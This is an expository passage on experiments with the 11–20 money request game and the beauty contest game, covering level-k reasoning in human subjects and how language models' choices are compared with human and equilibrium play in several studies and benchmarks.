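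The share of students who requested 20 nevertheless rose from 6 to 13 percent, and the share who requested 19 rose from 12 to 47 percent. The combined share who requested 17, 18 or 19 barely changed, at 79 percent. About as many students as before seem to have used level-k reasoning, but they stopped after fewer steps. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that these students saw that 20 had become more attractive, expected others to request it, and undercut it by one.

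Students may also have stopped at 17 because each further step gives up another certain shekel, and a student might be willing to risk three shekels for the bonus but not four. In the costless version, a player who chooses 20 receives 20 shekels, and a player who chooses any other number receives 17, plus the bonus of 20 if he is exactly one below the other player. Going below 19 therefore costs nothing extra. If money had been holding the students back, they should have chosen lower numbers in this version, but they chose higher ones. Forty percent chose 19, and only 9 percent chose 17.

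The result counts against the idea that people stopped at level 3 because each extra step cost them money. The test is imperfect, though, because the costless version also raises the price of the first step from one shekel to three and mentions 20 separately in the rules. Both changes could lead players to expect more choices of 20, which would make 19 more attractive. Arad and Rubinstein think the wording probably explains why the results resemble those of the cycle version.

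Students were randomly assigned a version of the game, so those who played the basic and cycle versions should have been about equally capable. Yet the most common level was 3 in the basic version and 1 in the cycle version, so the level a student showed can't have been a fixed limit on how far they could think.

Arad and Rubinstein similarly think that players stop at level 3 because they don't believe that others take more than two steps. They connect this belief with a finding by the psychologists Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall that most people fail to understand sentences in which two people's thoughts about each other are nested four deep, which corresponds to a level-4 player's reasoning. But they point out that the comparison is imperfect, because a player doesn't need to hold the whole sentence in mind. He can count down from 20 and remember only the last number.

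An experiment found a similar spread of levels in a very different game, set in a labour market, where workers can pay to reveal how productive they are. Their decisions identify their level. Levels 2 and 3 were again the most common. About 30 percent of players were at level 1 or below and 25 percent at level 4 or above, compared with 18 and 20 percent of requests in Tel Aviv. The limited depth of reasoning is therefore unlikely to be due to the use of the numbers from 11 to 20.

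### Finer steps change the level but not the request

Choo and Kaplan (2014), in *Explaining Behavior in the "11-20" Game*, wondered whether the game was too simple for its purpose. A player who has subtracted one from 20 can easily do it again, so levels 4, 5 and 6 should be common if people reason this way. To test the level-k interpretation, they divided the same range of money into smaller steps. In one version, players could request any multiple of 0.50 from 11 to 20 and won the bonus by asking for 0.50 or 1.00 less than the other player. In another, the step was 0.25, and players won the bonus by asking for 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1.00 less.

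If requests are grouped into bands one unit wide, every version has the same equilibrium, but the level-k predictions differ. A level-1 player requests the highest number below 20, which is 19, 19.50 or 19.75 depending on the step size.

Choo and Kaplan ran the games with economics students at the University of Exeter and compared two versions within each year's class. Students from the same class should have the same mix of levels whichever version they play.

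| | Steps of 1 | Steps of 0.50 | Steps of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 request | 19 | 19.50 | 19.75 |
| Level-2 request | 18 | 19 | 19.50 |
| Level-3 request | 17 | 18.50 | 19.25 |
| Students at levels 1 to 3, 2012 class | 73% | 41% | not run |
| Students at levels 1 to 3, 2013 class | not run | 40% | 7% |

The inferred levels changed a lot, but the amounts students requested in the 2013 class barely changed. In both of that year's versions, 37 percent of students requested more than 18 and at most 19. With steps of 0.25, a quarter of the class requested exactly 19, which counts as level 4 in that version.

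Under these rules, a player can have a good reason to request 19 without going through four steps of reasoning. With increments of 0.25, a request of 19 wins the bonus against 20, 19.75, 19.50 and 19.25, while 19.75 wins it only against 20. A player who isn't sure whether the other will request 20 or a little less can request 19 instead of 19.75, giving up another 0.75 to win the bonus in all four cases. One student expected many others to undercut 20 by requesting one of the four numbers from 19 to 19.75, and so requested 18.75, which undercuts all four. That took two steps of reasoning, but 18.75 is classified as level 5 in the level-k model.

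Arad and Rubinstein have a partial defence. Only one exact number wins in their game, whereas several requests can win in the finer versions, which makes those versions more like the traveler's dilemma. The students who played Choo and Kaplan's version with increments of 1 made choices statistically indistinguishable from those in Tel Aviv, and most of them described counting down from the top. The experiment therefore shows that a request doesn't reveal how many steps a player reasoned when several requests can win, but it doesn't show that people fail to reason in steps.

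Choo and Kaplan then fitted a level-k model and a cognitive hierarchy model, both of which assumed that players usually, but not always, choose the request that pays most. The estimated depth of reasoning depended heavily on the model. For the game with steps of 1, level 2 was the most common level under the level-k model, while the average under the cognitive hierarchy model was 4.1 steps. The level-k model fitted somewhat better in that session, but the two fitted about equally well in the other three. The cognitive hierarchy model gave more consistent estimates across versions of the game.

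### Moving 19 away from 20

Goeree and colleagues kept the numbers and changed their order. They showed players ten boxes in a row, each containing an amount of money. A player receives the amount in the box he picks, plus a bonus of 20 if his box is immediately to the left of the other player's. With the amounts in rising order, this is the ordinary 11–20 game. In the reversed version, the boxes contain

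19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 20.

The level-k model predicts that players will pick the same positions as before. A level-0 player still picks 20, and a level-1 player still picks the box next to it, even though that box now contains 11 and 19 is nine steps away from 20.

In the ordinary version, 72 students in Zurich behaved much like those in Tel Aviv, with 77 percent of choices at levels 1 to 3. In the reversed version, many of them still chose high amounts such as 19, which would be a level-9 choice. A simpler explanation is that picking 19 gives up only one point compared with the safe 20, so it is worth the risk if the chance that the other player picks 18 is above 5 percent. Picking 11 gives up nine points, so it is worth it only if the chance that the other player picks 20 is above 45 percent. Only 27 percent of choices were 20, so picking 11 averaged about 16.4 points, well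 below the 20 a player could have had for certain.

Goeree and colleagues explain the results with a model they call noisy introspection. Level 0 picks at random, and each higher level responds to the one below it, but imperfectly. The probability of picking an amount a is proportional to

e^(π(a)/μ),

where π(a) is the average payoff the player expects from a, and μ measures the noise. When μ is close to 0, the player always picks the best option, and when it is very large he picks at random. For the ordinary game, Goeree and colleagues estimated μ at 1.86, which means that an option worth one point more is about 1.7 times as likely to be picked. Players in this model also know that others make mistakes, so they expect a spread of choices instead of a single number.

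The students' predictions support this last assumption. Goeree and colleagues asked them how many of the 23 other people in the session would pick each box. Across the versions with amounts from 11 to 20, nobody put all 23 in one box, and 87 percent of the predictions were spread over three to seven boxes. The strict level-k model, in which a player is certain that everybody else is one level below him, can't describe these students. Arad and Rubinstein's looser definition still could, because it only requires the level below to be the most likely one. But how much doubt it allows depends on how little a player gives up at each step, and in the reversed version he gives up nine points at the first step.

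Goeree and colleagues fitted each model to the ordinary game and used it to predict choices in five others, including a set with amounts from 1 to 10. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect match with the observed frequencies, noisy introspection scored 81 and the level-k models scored between 17 and 60. However, one of the five games, which reverses the amounts from 1 to 10 and has a bonus of only 8, is a poor test of the level-k model. Undercutting 10 in that game pays 9, so a player who expects the other to pick 10 should pick 10 too.

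Quantal response equilibrium scored 79, almost as high as noisy introspection. Its players make the same kind of payoff-sensitive mistakes, but their beliefs about others are correct on average and nobody has a level. It can also explain why 17, 18 and 19 were popular in Tel Aviv, since all three earned more than 20 on average against the other students' choices. A model without levels can therefore predict these requests about as well as a model with them. The evidence favouring step-by-step reasoning comes from the written explanations, so a researcher who has only the numbers doesn't have it.

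### Random and hurried choices can look deep

Lower requests in the 11–20 game count as deeper reasoning, so a careless choice can look like a sophisticated one. A player who picks one of the ten numbers at random will request 16 or lower 60 percent of the time and score an average of 4.5 levels. That is higher than the 2.9 levels the Tel Aviv students averaged if every request is taken at face value.

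In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter (2013) had people play the game with and without time pressure. They confirmed that reasoning without time pressure was shallow and far from equilibrium, and repeating the game hardly changed this. Under time pressure, choices moved closer to the equilibrium, "perhaps coincidentally" in their words. They argue that people in a hurry rely on intuition and feel less drawn to the high numbers. The equilibrium has many more requests of 15 and 16 than people usually make, so a move towards it can raise the measured depth, even though people seem unlikely to reason further ahead when they have less time to think.

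The same person's choices also vary. The students in Goeree and colleagues' experiment played each game three times without learning their results. In 27 percent of cases they picked the same box every time, and in 26 percent they picked three different boxes. Some of this variation may come from students reconsidering, because the payment rule changed between rounds and they had to predict what others would do before the last one. But a student's choice a few minutes later would often have implied a different level.

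If a player's depth of reasoning is stable, it should also be similar in the 11–20 game and the beauty contest game. *Gender Differences in Strategic Reasoning* reports an online experiment in which more than 1,000 people played both. Men took more steps of reasoning on average, but women behaved more consistently across the games, so the level measured in one game was a less reliable guide to the other for men.

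### What a player can do and what he expects of others

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, distinguish a player's cognitive bound, the highest level he can work out in a given game, from the level he actually plays. The level-k model usually treats them as the same. In the simplest form of Alaoui and Penta's model, a player plays one level above the level he expects of his opponent, or at his cognitive bound if that is lower. For example, somebody who can reason to level 5 but expects his opponent to play at level 2 will play at level 3.

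The bound can change with the stakes. Alaoui and Penta model thinking as if each further step took mental effort and had a value that depends on the game's payoffs. A player stops as soon as the next step would take more effort than it is worth. Alaoui and Penta don't assume that people make this calculation consciously.

They tested the model with 120 students in Barcelona, using a modified 11–20 game in which players who request the same number each receive 10 extra tokens. The best response to 11 is then 11 instead of 20, so the reasoning no longer cycles back to 20. The change also creates an equilibrium in which both players request 11, which the original game was designed to avoid.

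In half of the sessions, Alaoui and Penta divided the students by subject, into a humanities group and a mathematics and sciences group. In the other half, they divided them into high and low scorers on a test of logic and strategic puzzles. Each student knew their own group and played against opponents from both groups. The bonus was 20 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others.

Alaoui and Penta (2017) report in *Reasoning about Others’ Reasoning* that students in both groups made lower requests when they faced scientists or high scorers than when they faced humanities students or low scorers. They also made lower requests when the bonus was 80. In another treatment, two humanities students played each other, and a science student played against the number that one of them had picked. Science students and high scorers made higher requests in this treatment than when they faced an opponent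 from the other group directly. They seem to have understood that the same opponent would play differently against a different person.

The effect of the larger bonus is harder to interpret, because a larger bonus can lower a player's request without any deeper reasoning. Take a student who expects 45 percent of opponents to request 20 and 55 percent to request 19. With a bonus of 20, requesting 19 earns an average of 33.5 tokens (counting the extra 10 for ties) and requesting 18 earns 29. With a bonus of 80, the averages are 60.5 and 62. The student should now switch from 19 to 18, even though their beliefs and their understanding of the game haven't changed.

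In the 2017 paper, Alaoui and Penta used a tutorial to separate students' reasoning ability from their expectations of others more directly. After the first rounds, 80 of the students received an explanation of how perfectly rational players would reason their way down to 11, then played again with a bonus of 20 against opponents who had not received it. Students who had already understood the game and chosen a number only because of what they expected of others would have no reason to change it, while those who had reasoned as far as they could would now be able to go further.

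| Group | Opponents | Change in average request after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and high scorers | own group | −0.71 |
| Scientists and high scorers | other group | no significant change |
| Humanities students and low scorers | own group | −0.85 |
| Humanities students and low scorers | other group | −1.92 |

The largest change came from humanities students and low scorers who faced opponents they regarded as more sophisticated. At least some of them had been playing at the limit of their understanding. Scientists and high scorers hardly changed their requests against the other group, which suggests that they had already understood more than their requests showed. This is also evidence against the possibility that the tutorial, which ends at 11, lowered requests just by making people think of low numbers, because that should have lowered these requests too.

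Arad and Rubinstein's explanation, that players stop because they expect others to stop, therefore holds only for some players and situations. Expectations still mattered after all the students had heard the same tutorial, which should have left few of them held back by a lack of understanding. Compared with their requests when playing against their own group, scientists and high scorers requested on average 1.06 tokens more against the other group, while humanities students and low scorers requested 1.14 fewer. Each difference is about one level in the level-k model.

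## What should a model's answers be compared with?

Whether 19 is a good answer in the 11–20 game depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Researchers compare language models' choices with the Nash equilibrium or with people's choices, or they compare the models' earnings with what other choices would have earned against the same opponent. A model can do well by one standard and badly by another.

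### Three yardsticks

Comparing a model's answers with the Nash equilibrium tests whether it plays like a perfectly rational player who expects everyone else to be perfectly rational too. Researchers can work out the equilibrium from the rules, without any data on people. But it's a poor guide to how to play unless the other players also follow it.

Comparing a model's answers with the distribution of human answers tests whether the model answers as people do. Anyone who wants to use a model as a human surrogate needs this comparison, which is the main one Gao and colleagues make. It doesn't measure skill, because if some people guess carelessly, a good surrogate has to do so about as often.

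A model's payoff shows whether it plays well against a particular opponent, which the researcher has to specify. A request for 18 shekels earns 38 against a player who always requests 19, but 18 against one who always requests 17.

The table applies all three standards to the 11–20 game. The payoffs are calculated from the percentages that Arad and Rubinstein published. Each request earns its own amount plus 20 times the share of opponents who request one shekel more.

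| Request | Equilibrium odds | Share of Tel Aviv students | Average payoff against the students | Average payoff against equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 | 20 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 | 20 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 | 20 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 | 20 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 | 20 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 | 20 |
| 14 | 0% | 6% | 14.2 | 19 |
| 13 | 0% | 3% | 14.2 | 13 |
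| 12 | 0% | 0% | 12.6 | 12 |
| 11 | 0% | 4% | 11.0 | 11 |

A request of 17 earns the most against the students. The first two steps of reasoning down from 20 together gain 0.4 shekels, the third gains 2.6, the fourth loses 0.6 and the fifth loses 6.2. A model that reasoned to level 5 and requested 15 would therefore earn less than one that requested 20 without reasoning at all. The six requests from 15 to 20 all earn the same against equilibrium play, so payoff can't distinguish level 0 from level 5 there.

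A player who followed the equilibrium odds against the students would average 20.3 shekels a game, the same as the students averaged against one another. That is 2.7 shekels less than the average from always requesting 17. But 70 percent of the time, a request of 17 pays only 17 shekels, so a cautious player could reasonably prefer a guaranteed 20.

In the beauty contest game, the equilibrium choice does even worse. In a group of five or more, the only player to guess 0 is certain to lose. The target is two thirds of the whole group's average, which in a group that size is more than half of the other players' average. At least one of the others must have guessed their average or less, and that guess is closer to the target than 0 is. Against Nagel's students, the best guess was about 25.

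Kader and Lee acknowledge that deeper reasoning, even all the way to equilibrium, doesn't always lead to a better result. They name the two-player beauty contest as an exception, because the lower number always wins. A model that chooses 0 in that version does well by the equilibrium and payoff standards but doesn't match typical human play, since few of Grosskopf and Nagel's students chose 0 at first.

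*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) objects to using payoff as a measure of reasoning. In its example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each loses 8 points. If only one chooses A, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both choose B, each gets 1. Suppose one player chooses at random and the other knows this. The second player's best response is B, which earns him 0.5 points on average, while the first player, who does no reasoning, averages 3.

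This is a good reason not to rank two players by their earnings. It is a weaker objection to comparing a player's payoff with the most he could have earned against the same opponent. In the example, choosing A would have lost the second player 1.5 points on average, so he did as well as he could. By this measure, a player facing the Tel Aviv students gives up nothing by requesting 17 shekels, 2.8 shekels by requesting 19, and 6.8 by requesting 15.

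### Measuring the distance from human choices

To measure how far a model's answers are from people's, Gao and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P(x) be the share of people who chose the number x, Q(x) the share of the model's runs that produced it, and M(x) the average of the two. The divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/M(x)),

where the sums run over all the numbers, and a number with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. If the two distributions are identical, every logarithm is zero and so is the divergence. If they have no number in common, each share is twice the average, and the divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.693.

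GPT-4 requested 19 in all 1,000 of Gao and colleagues' runs, and 12 percent of the students did, so the average share for that number is 56 percent. The model's sum is ln(1/0.56), or 0.580. The students' sum is 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.56) for those who requested 19, plus 0.88 × ln 2 for everybody else, or 0.425 in total. The average of the two sums is 0.5025, the figure Gao and colleagues report.

The table compares this with other ways of playing. Only the value for 19 comes from Gao and colleagues, and the others are calculated from the Tel Aviv percentages.

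| Way of playing | Divergence from the Tel Aviv students |
|---|---|
| Always 12 | 0.693 |
| Always 15 | 0.665 |
| Always 11 | 0.608 |
| Always 20, or always 16 | 0.578 |
| Always 19 | 0.5025 |
| Always 18 | 0.342 |
| Always 17 | 0.328 |
| Equilibrium odds | 0.166 |
| All ten numbers equally likely | 0.137 |

A model that always gives the same answer can't score better than 0.328, even if it gives the most common human answer, which also earns the most against these students. A program that picks numbers at random scores 0.137, which is closer to the students' answers than equilibrium play and much closer than any of the eight models with the standard prompt, which all scored 0.39 or higher.

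The measure therefore penalises a lack of variety most heavily. GPT-3.5 scored 0.4167, better than GPT-4, because its answers were more spread out, although it misread the rules in some of its explanations. A low divergence is necessary for a good surrogate, but it isn't evidence that the model reached its answers the way people do.

The measure also ignores the order of the numbers. A model that always requests 15 is closer to the students' average of 17.1 than one that always requests 11, but it gets a worse score because only 1 percent of students chose 15, while 4 percent chose 11.

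Kader and Lee use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which takes the order of the answers into account. It measures the largest gap between two groups in the share of answers at or below any given number. For a model that always requests 19, the gap is 82 percentage points, because 82 percent of the students requested 18 or less. The gap is 86 points for a model that always requests 15 and 96 for one that always requests 11. But Kader and Lee also use the test to decide whether people or models are "more rational", and they count lower requests as more rational even though, below 17, lower requests earned less against the students. They partly avoid this problem by excluding models whose low requests they classify as random.

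Even two groups of people from the same population would not have a divergence of exactly zero. With samples of 1,000 and 108, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.01, by a rough calculation. Gao and colleagues check whether a divergence is larger than chance would explain with a permutation test:

1. Calculate the divergence between the model's 1,000 answers and the 108 students' answers.
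2. Put all 1,108 answers together and deal them at random into new groups of 1,000 and 108.
3. Calculate the divergence between the new groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 random divergences.
5. Find the share of these that are at least as large as the original one. This share is the p-value.

If the model and the students were drawing from the same distribution, it wouldn't matter who gave which answer, and the original divergence would be similar to the random ones. The p-value was below 0.0001 for all eight models. The test only rules out identical distributions, so a model could fail it and still be close enough to the students for some purposes. The size of the divergence is more informative, and it was far above 0.01 for every model.

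### What a thousand runs of one model represent

Kader and Lee liken 100 runs of a model to 100 laboratory subjects, and in both cases no answer can influence another. But the subjects differ in what they know, how hard they think and what they expect of one another, while the runs use the same trained model and prompt and differ because of random draws. A researcher can reduce the variation between runs by lowering the model's temperature setting.

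Running one model a thousand times on one prompt gives a precise estimate of how it answers that prompt, but little evidence of how it would respond to different wording or how other models would answer. For conclusions about language models in general, Gao and colleagues therefore have a sample of eight models, even though they collected 8,000 answers.

The runs may be more like one person's mixed strategy. An opponent who faces a fresh run of the model has the same chances whether or not its randomness is deliberate, so for predicting payoffs, the shares of the model's answers across runs are its strategy. These shares aren't evidence that the model has worked out that it should randomise, because its answers are drawn randomly in any case. To test for that, a researcher could ask the model what probabilities it would use and why.

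A single request is a weak test of the equilibrium of the 11–20 game, because every number from 15 to 20 is possible in equilibrium and only a request from 11 to 14 would count against it. Kader and Lee leave the mixed equilibrium out of their analysis because they ask the models for one action rather than a set of probabilities. Researchers can test the equilibrium with many runs if they treat the runs as one strategy. A model that always answers 19 would fail this test, because no fixed number is an equilibrium strategy.

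The same limit applies to people. Arad and Rubinstein collected one request from each student and rejected the hypothesis that the group's requests followed the equilibrium odds (p < 0.0001). This doesn't show whether any one student was randomising. If every student had a fixed favourite number and the right share of students favoured each number, the group would still match the equilibrium odds.

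Comparing many runs of a model with many people is therefore appropriate when the model is supposed to stand in for a population, but less appropriate for judging whether it behaves like an individual person. A student who requested 17 a thousand times in a row would have a divergence of 0.328 from his own classmates and would also fail the permutation test. Real students vary more than this, but less than a whole class does. Those in Goeree and colleagues' experiment often changed their choice from one round to the next.

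### Which people to compare with

Most comparisons between models and people in the 11–20 game use the answers of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv, whom Arad and Rubinstein call relatively sophisticated. Gao and colleagues also gave the game to 143 paid participants in the United States, recruited through the website Prolific. These participants generally reasoned less deeply than the students, though their requests varied about as much. The models' answers didn't match those of either group.

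The choice of human sample affects how large the gap between models and people appears. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the models reasoned less deeply than people, by about two levels. The models usually requested 19 or 20, while the Tel Aviv students' most common request was 17. The gap would be smaller if the models were compared with the American participants. A company that wants to simulate American consumers has little reason to prefer the Tel Aviv students as its standard.

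Human samples differ even more in the beauty contest game. A model that guesses 19 matches the average *Financial Times* reader but is far below the average of Nagel's students. The difference remains when guesses are converted into levels. Kader and Lee fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to several sets of human data and estimated an average of 0.00 steps for Nagel's students, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.00 to 1.09. For a version that doesn't state the number of players, they used data from the newspaper study by Bosch-Domènech and colleagues and estimated an average of 3.01 steps. A model that took two steps would be above the first human average and below the second, although the fraction is two thirds in both games.

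An average of zero steps is also hard to reconcile with Nagel's finding that almost half of her students' guesses fell near level 1 or level 2. Part of the gap between the two samples may therefore come from how the model fits the data rather than from differences between the people.

A model used as a stand-in for people should be compared with a sample from the population it is supposed to represent. If the model will instead play or negotiate against people, the sample should come from its likely opponents, and the comparison should measure the model's payoff against them rather than how similar its answers are to theirs.

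### How benchmarks score the games

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to rank models. A single score doesn't show what the answers were compared with, so the rule is worth checking. Two recent benchmarks that include the beauty contest game score a model's answers by their distance from equilibrium.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, have ten copies of a model play the beauty contest game for twenty rounds. Their formula is the average distance of the guesses above the lowest permitted number, which would make lower scores better, but in their published scores higher is better. *SelfGoal* (2024), which reuses the game to test a method for AI agents, gives the scoring rule as 100 minus the average number chosen. Under that rule, a model that always answers 0 scores 100, while one that always answers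 25, the best guess against Nagel's students, scores 75.

Averaging over twenty rounds also mixes reasoning about others with learning from results. If every copy starts at 50 and then guesses two thirds of the previous round's average, the guesses average 7.5 over the twenty rounds, for a score of 92.5. Copies that start at 22 and never change their guess score only 78, although their first guess is two levels deeper. The best of the thirteen models that Huang and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 95.4, which is only 2.9 points more than simple adjustment to earlier rounds would earn. They observed such adjustment in GPT-3.5, which scored 65.4 in a run where its copies guessed 50 or close to it in the first round and went lower in later ones.

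Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, also have copies of a model play one another. They score each guess by how close it is to equilibrium and compare the scores with those of people. A model beats the human score by guessing closer to 0 than people do, so the comparison doesn't test whether the model resembles people. The overall game theory score combines the beauty contest with games in which the equilibrium is to betray a partner or contribute nothing to a shared pot, so a cooperative model gets a low score for rationality.

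People scored 0.72 overall, and the only model to score higher was Google's text-bison, with 0.78. Zhou and colleagues conclude that games are too complex for most models because players need to anticipate others' strategies. The scoring rule for the beauty contest can't support this conclusion, because a model that fully understood the game but expected its opponents to guess like ordinary people would also get a low score. So would most of the newspaper readers who worked out the equilibrium and deliberately chose another number.

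*CHBench* uses fitted levels of reasoning instead, though it includes neither the beauty contest nor the 11–20 game. Liu and colleagues have pairs of models play fifteen games with two or three options per player, for 30 rounds each. They then use maximum likelihood to find the mix of levels that makes the observed choices most probable, and report the average level. This measure doesn't reward a model for facing a weak opponent or having favourable payoffs, and it doesn't treat equilibrium as the only good answer.

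The language models' ranking depends on which model of reasoning the researchers fit. Under the level-k model, Llama 3.1 70B ranks first of the six language models in the basic condition, with an average level of 1.13, just ahead of GPT-4o at 1.10. Under the cognitive hierarchy model, GPT-4o ranks first with 1.25, and Llama falls to third with 0.75. Researchers also can't use some of the fifteen games to distinguish between levels of reasoning. One is a prisoner's dilemma, in which players at level 1 and level 3 choose the same option because it is better whatever the other player does.

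Memory causes a problem similar to the one in Nagel's later rounds. When Liu and colleagues gave all six language models a record of earlier rounds, each one's average level rose under both models of reasoning. A player who can see what an opponent has been doing can respond to it without thinking about the opponent's reasoning.

Fitted levels also depend on how a single model is specified. Arad and Rubinstein estimated an average of 2.36 steps for the Tel Aviv students under the cognitive hierarchy model, while Kader and Lee estimated 3.14 from the same 108 choices. In Arad and Rubinstein's version, a player makes the request that earns the most against the mix of lower types, and he reaches 17 at the third step. In Kader and Lee's, he averages the lower types' requests, rounds the result and subtracts one. When the estimated average is 3.14 steps, he reaches 17 only at the fourth step.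 Kader and Lee's rule doesn't always give a best response. If half of the lower types request 20 and half request 18, their average is 19 and the rule gives 18, which doesn't win the bonus against either request.

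## How do language models play the two games?

In the beauty contest game, language models' average guesses range from near 0 to near 50, depending on the model and the setup. In the 11–20 game, most models tested in early 2024 requested 19 or 20. Later reasoning models guess lower in the beauty contest, but they don't consistently request lower amounts in the 11–20 game.

### Early beauty contest experiments

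Three papers from 2024 tested language models on the beauty contest game: *Economics Arena for Large Language Models* by Shangmin Guo and colleagues, *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-Based Agents in Beauty Contests* by Siting Lu, and *Strategizing with AI* by Dmitry Dagaev, Sofiia Paklina and Petr Parshakov. Gao and colleagues cite all three as evidence that models reason at least as deeply as people in this game. Other results from the same period suggest that this claim is too general.

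Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a five-player version with a fraction of 0.8 and numbers from 1 to 100. They converted an average guess g into a depth of reasoning with the formula

k = ln(g/50) / ln(p),

where p is the fraction. When they simply asked for a number, GPT-4's first guesses had a depth of 0.25, which corresponds to an average of about 47. By the same formula, people in laboratory experiments with a fraction of two thirds had a depth of 0.87.

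The experiment's main aim was to make the model reason more deeply. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the model first predicts each opponent's choice in a separate session, using the rules and that opponent's earlier choices. It then receives the predictions and picks its own number. They call this K=2. With K=3, each simulated opponent first simulates its own opponents in the same way. Following the published procedure literally, a single choice against four opponents takes 5 queries with K=2 and 21 with K=3.

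| How GPT-4 chose its number | Depth in the first round | Rounds won against GPT-4 asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 0.25 | 43% |
| Asked to predict the opponents first, in one session | 0.57 | 61% |
| Asked to think step by step | 1.25 | 67% |
| Simulated its opponents (K=2) | 1.18 | 82% |
| Simulated opponents who simulate others (K=3) | 1.89 | 77% |

Each layer of simulation added a little less than one level. Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-4's depth of 1.89 is close to the 1.91 they calculate for newspaper readers. But the readers' guesses averaged 23.1 and GPT-4's averaged 32.8, and the depths match only because the readers played with a fraction of two thirds and GPT-4 played with 0.8. With two thirds, a guess of 32.8 would have a depth of 1.04. The comparison assumes that people would take as many steps with 0.8 as they do with two thirds.

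Greater depth in the first round didn't always lead to more wins. Thinking step by step produced slightly lower first guesses than K=2 but won fewer rounds. Each game lasted ten rounds, and Zhang and colleagues found that the simulations predicted opponents' choices more accurately as the game went on. Much of K=2's advantage therefore probably came from predicting how opponents would adjust.

They also suggest that reasoning exactly one level deeper than the opponents is best, because K=3 did 5 points worse than K=2 against direct answers but 8 points better against K=2 opponents (60 percent of rounds, compared with 52). This makes sense in theory, but each percentage comes from only 100 rounds, so both differences could easily be due to chance.

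With the simulation method, the older GPT-3.5 won an average of 29 percent of rounds against six kinds of GPT-4 opponent, while GPT-4 won 18 percent when asked directly. These results don't show how the models play by default, because the researchers' program specifies whose reasoning the model simulates and in what order.

### A reworded game for two

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) tested four models on the two-player beauty contest in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*. They reworded the rules to make the models less likely to rely on published analyses of the game. They had each model play 25 independent rounds and compared its guesses with those of the students and professionals in Grosskopf and Nagel's study.

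They measured depth with the usual conversion from the average guess. As a second measure, they had the model count the nested beliefs in its own written reasoning, where a nested belief is, for example, a belief about what the opponent believes.

| Player | Average guess | Level implied by the guess | Average number of nested beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.6 | 0.84 | not measured |
| Professionals | 27.7 | 1.45 | not measured |
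| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 2.92 | 2.57 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.69 | 2.27 |

All four models guessed lower on average than the students, and three guessed lower than the professionals. About 10 percent of the students and 36 percent of the professionals chose 0, which can't lose in a two-player game, but none of the models ever did. GPT-4o's guesses would beat most students, though they don't seem to reflect the fact that 0 is always a safe choice.

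Trencsenyi and colleagues suspect the training data are responsible, since most published work covers larger groups, in which 0 isn't an obvious choice. They asked each model to predict the opponent's number and then respond to it, which may also have contributed by drawing attention away from the fact that 0 is a best response to any number.

The depth of reasoning implied by a model's guesses can differ from the depth in its written explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described equally many nested beliefs, yet their guesses were almost 7 apart. GPT-4o's guesses imply 3.7 levels, but its explanations contain only 2.3. Part of the difference comes from converting guesses to levels by assuming that each level multiplies the guess by two thirds. With two players, a player hits the target exactly by choosing half the opponent's number. If each level halves the guess instead,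 GPT-4o's average guess of 11.2 corresponds to level 2.2, close to the 2.3 in its explanations.

### The 11–20 game in early 2024

Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game partly because models were less likely to have memorised it. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3 (70 and 8 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (13 and 7 billion). The prompt contained only the rules and a request for a number and a reason in a fixed format.

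GPT-4 requested 19 in every run. Claude 3 Opus almost always requested 19 too, and Claude 3 Sonnet almost always requested 20. GPT-3.5's requests covered the whole range and averaged 15.5. It often explained requests of 12, 15 or 16 by falsely claiming that they brought the highest possible payoff, so its low average is not good evidence that it reasoned more deeply than the other three commercial models.

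A high request could also come from misreading the rules. Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes explained its request of 20 as a way to guarantee 20 shekels, which is how a level-0 player is supposed to think. At other times it claimed that 20 would win the bonus if the other player requested 19, which gets the rule backwards. The level-k model counts the request as level 0 in both cases.

Gao and colleagues also used Arad and Rubinstein's two variants. In the cycle version, a player who requests 20 wins the bonus if the other player requests 11. In the costless version, every number below 20 pays 17 shekels before any bonus. The table shows the average request in each version, with the students' averages calculated from the published percentages.

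| Player | Basic | Cycle | Costless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv students | 17.1 | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4 | 19.00 | 19.00 | 19.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19.01 | 19.06 | 19.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.99 | 19.46 | 19.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.51 | 15.34 | 19.00 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus hardly reacted to the changes. In the basic version, GPT-4 said it didn't go lower partly because it would give up money. In the costless version, going below 19 gives up nothing, but GPT-4 still chose 19 every time, so its stated reason explains at most part of its choice.

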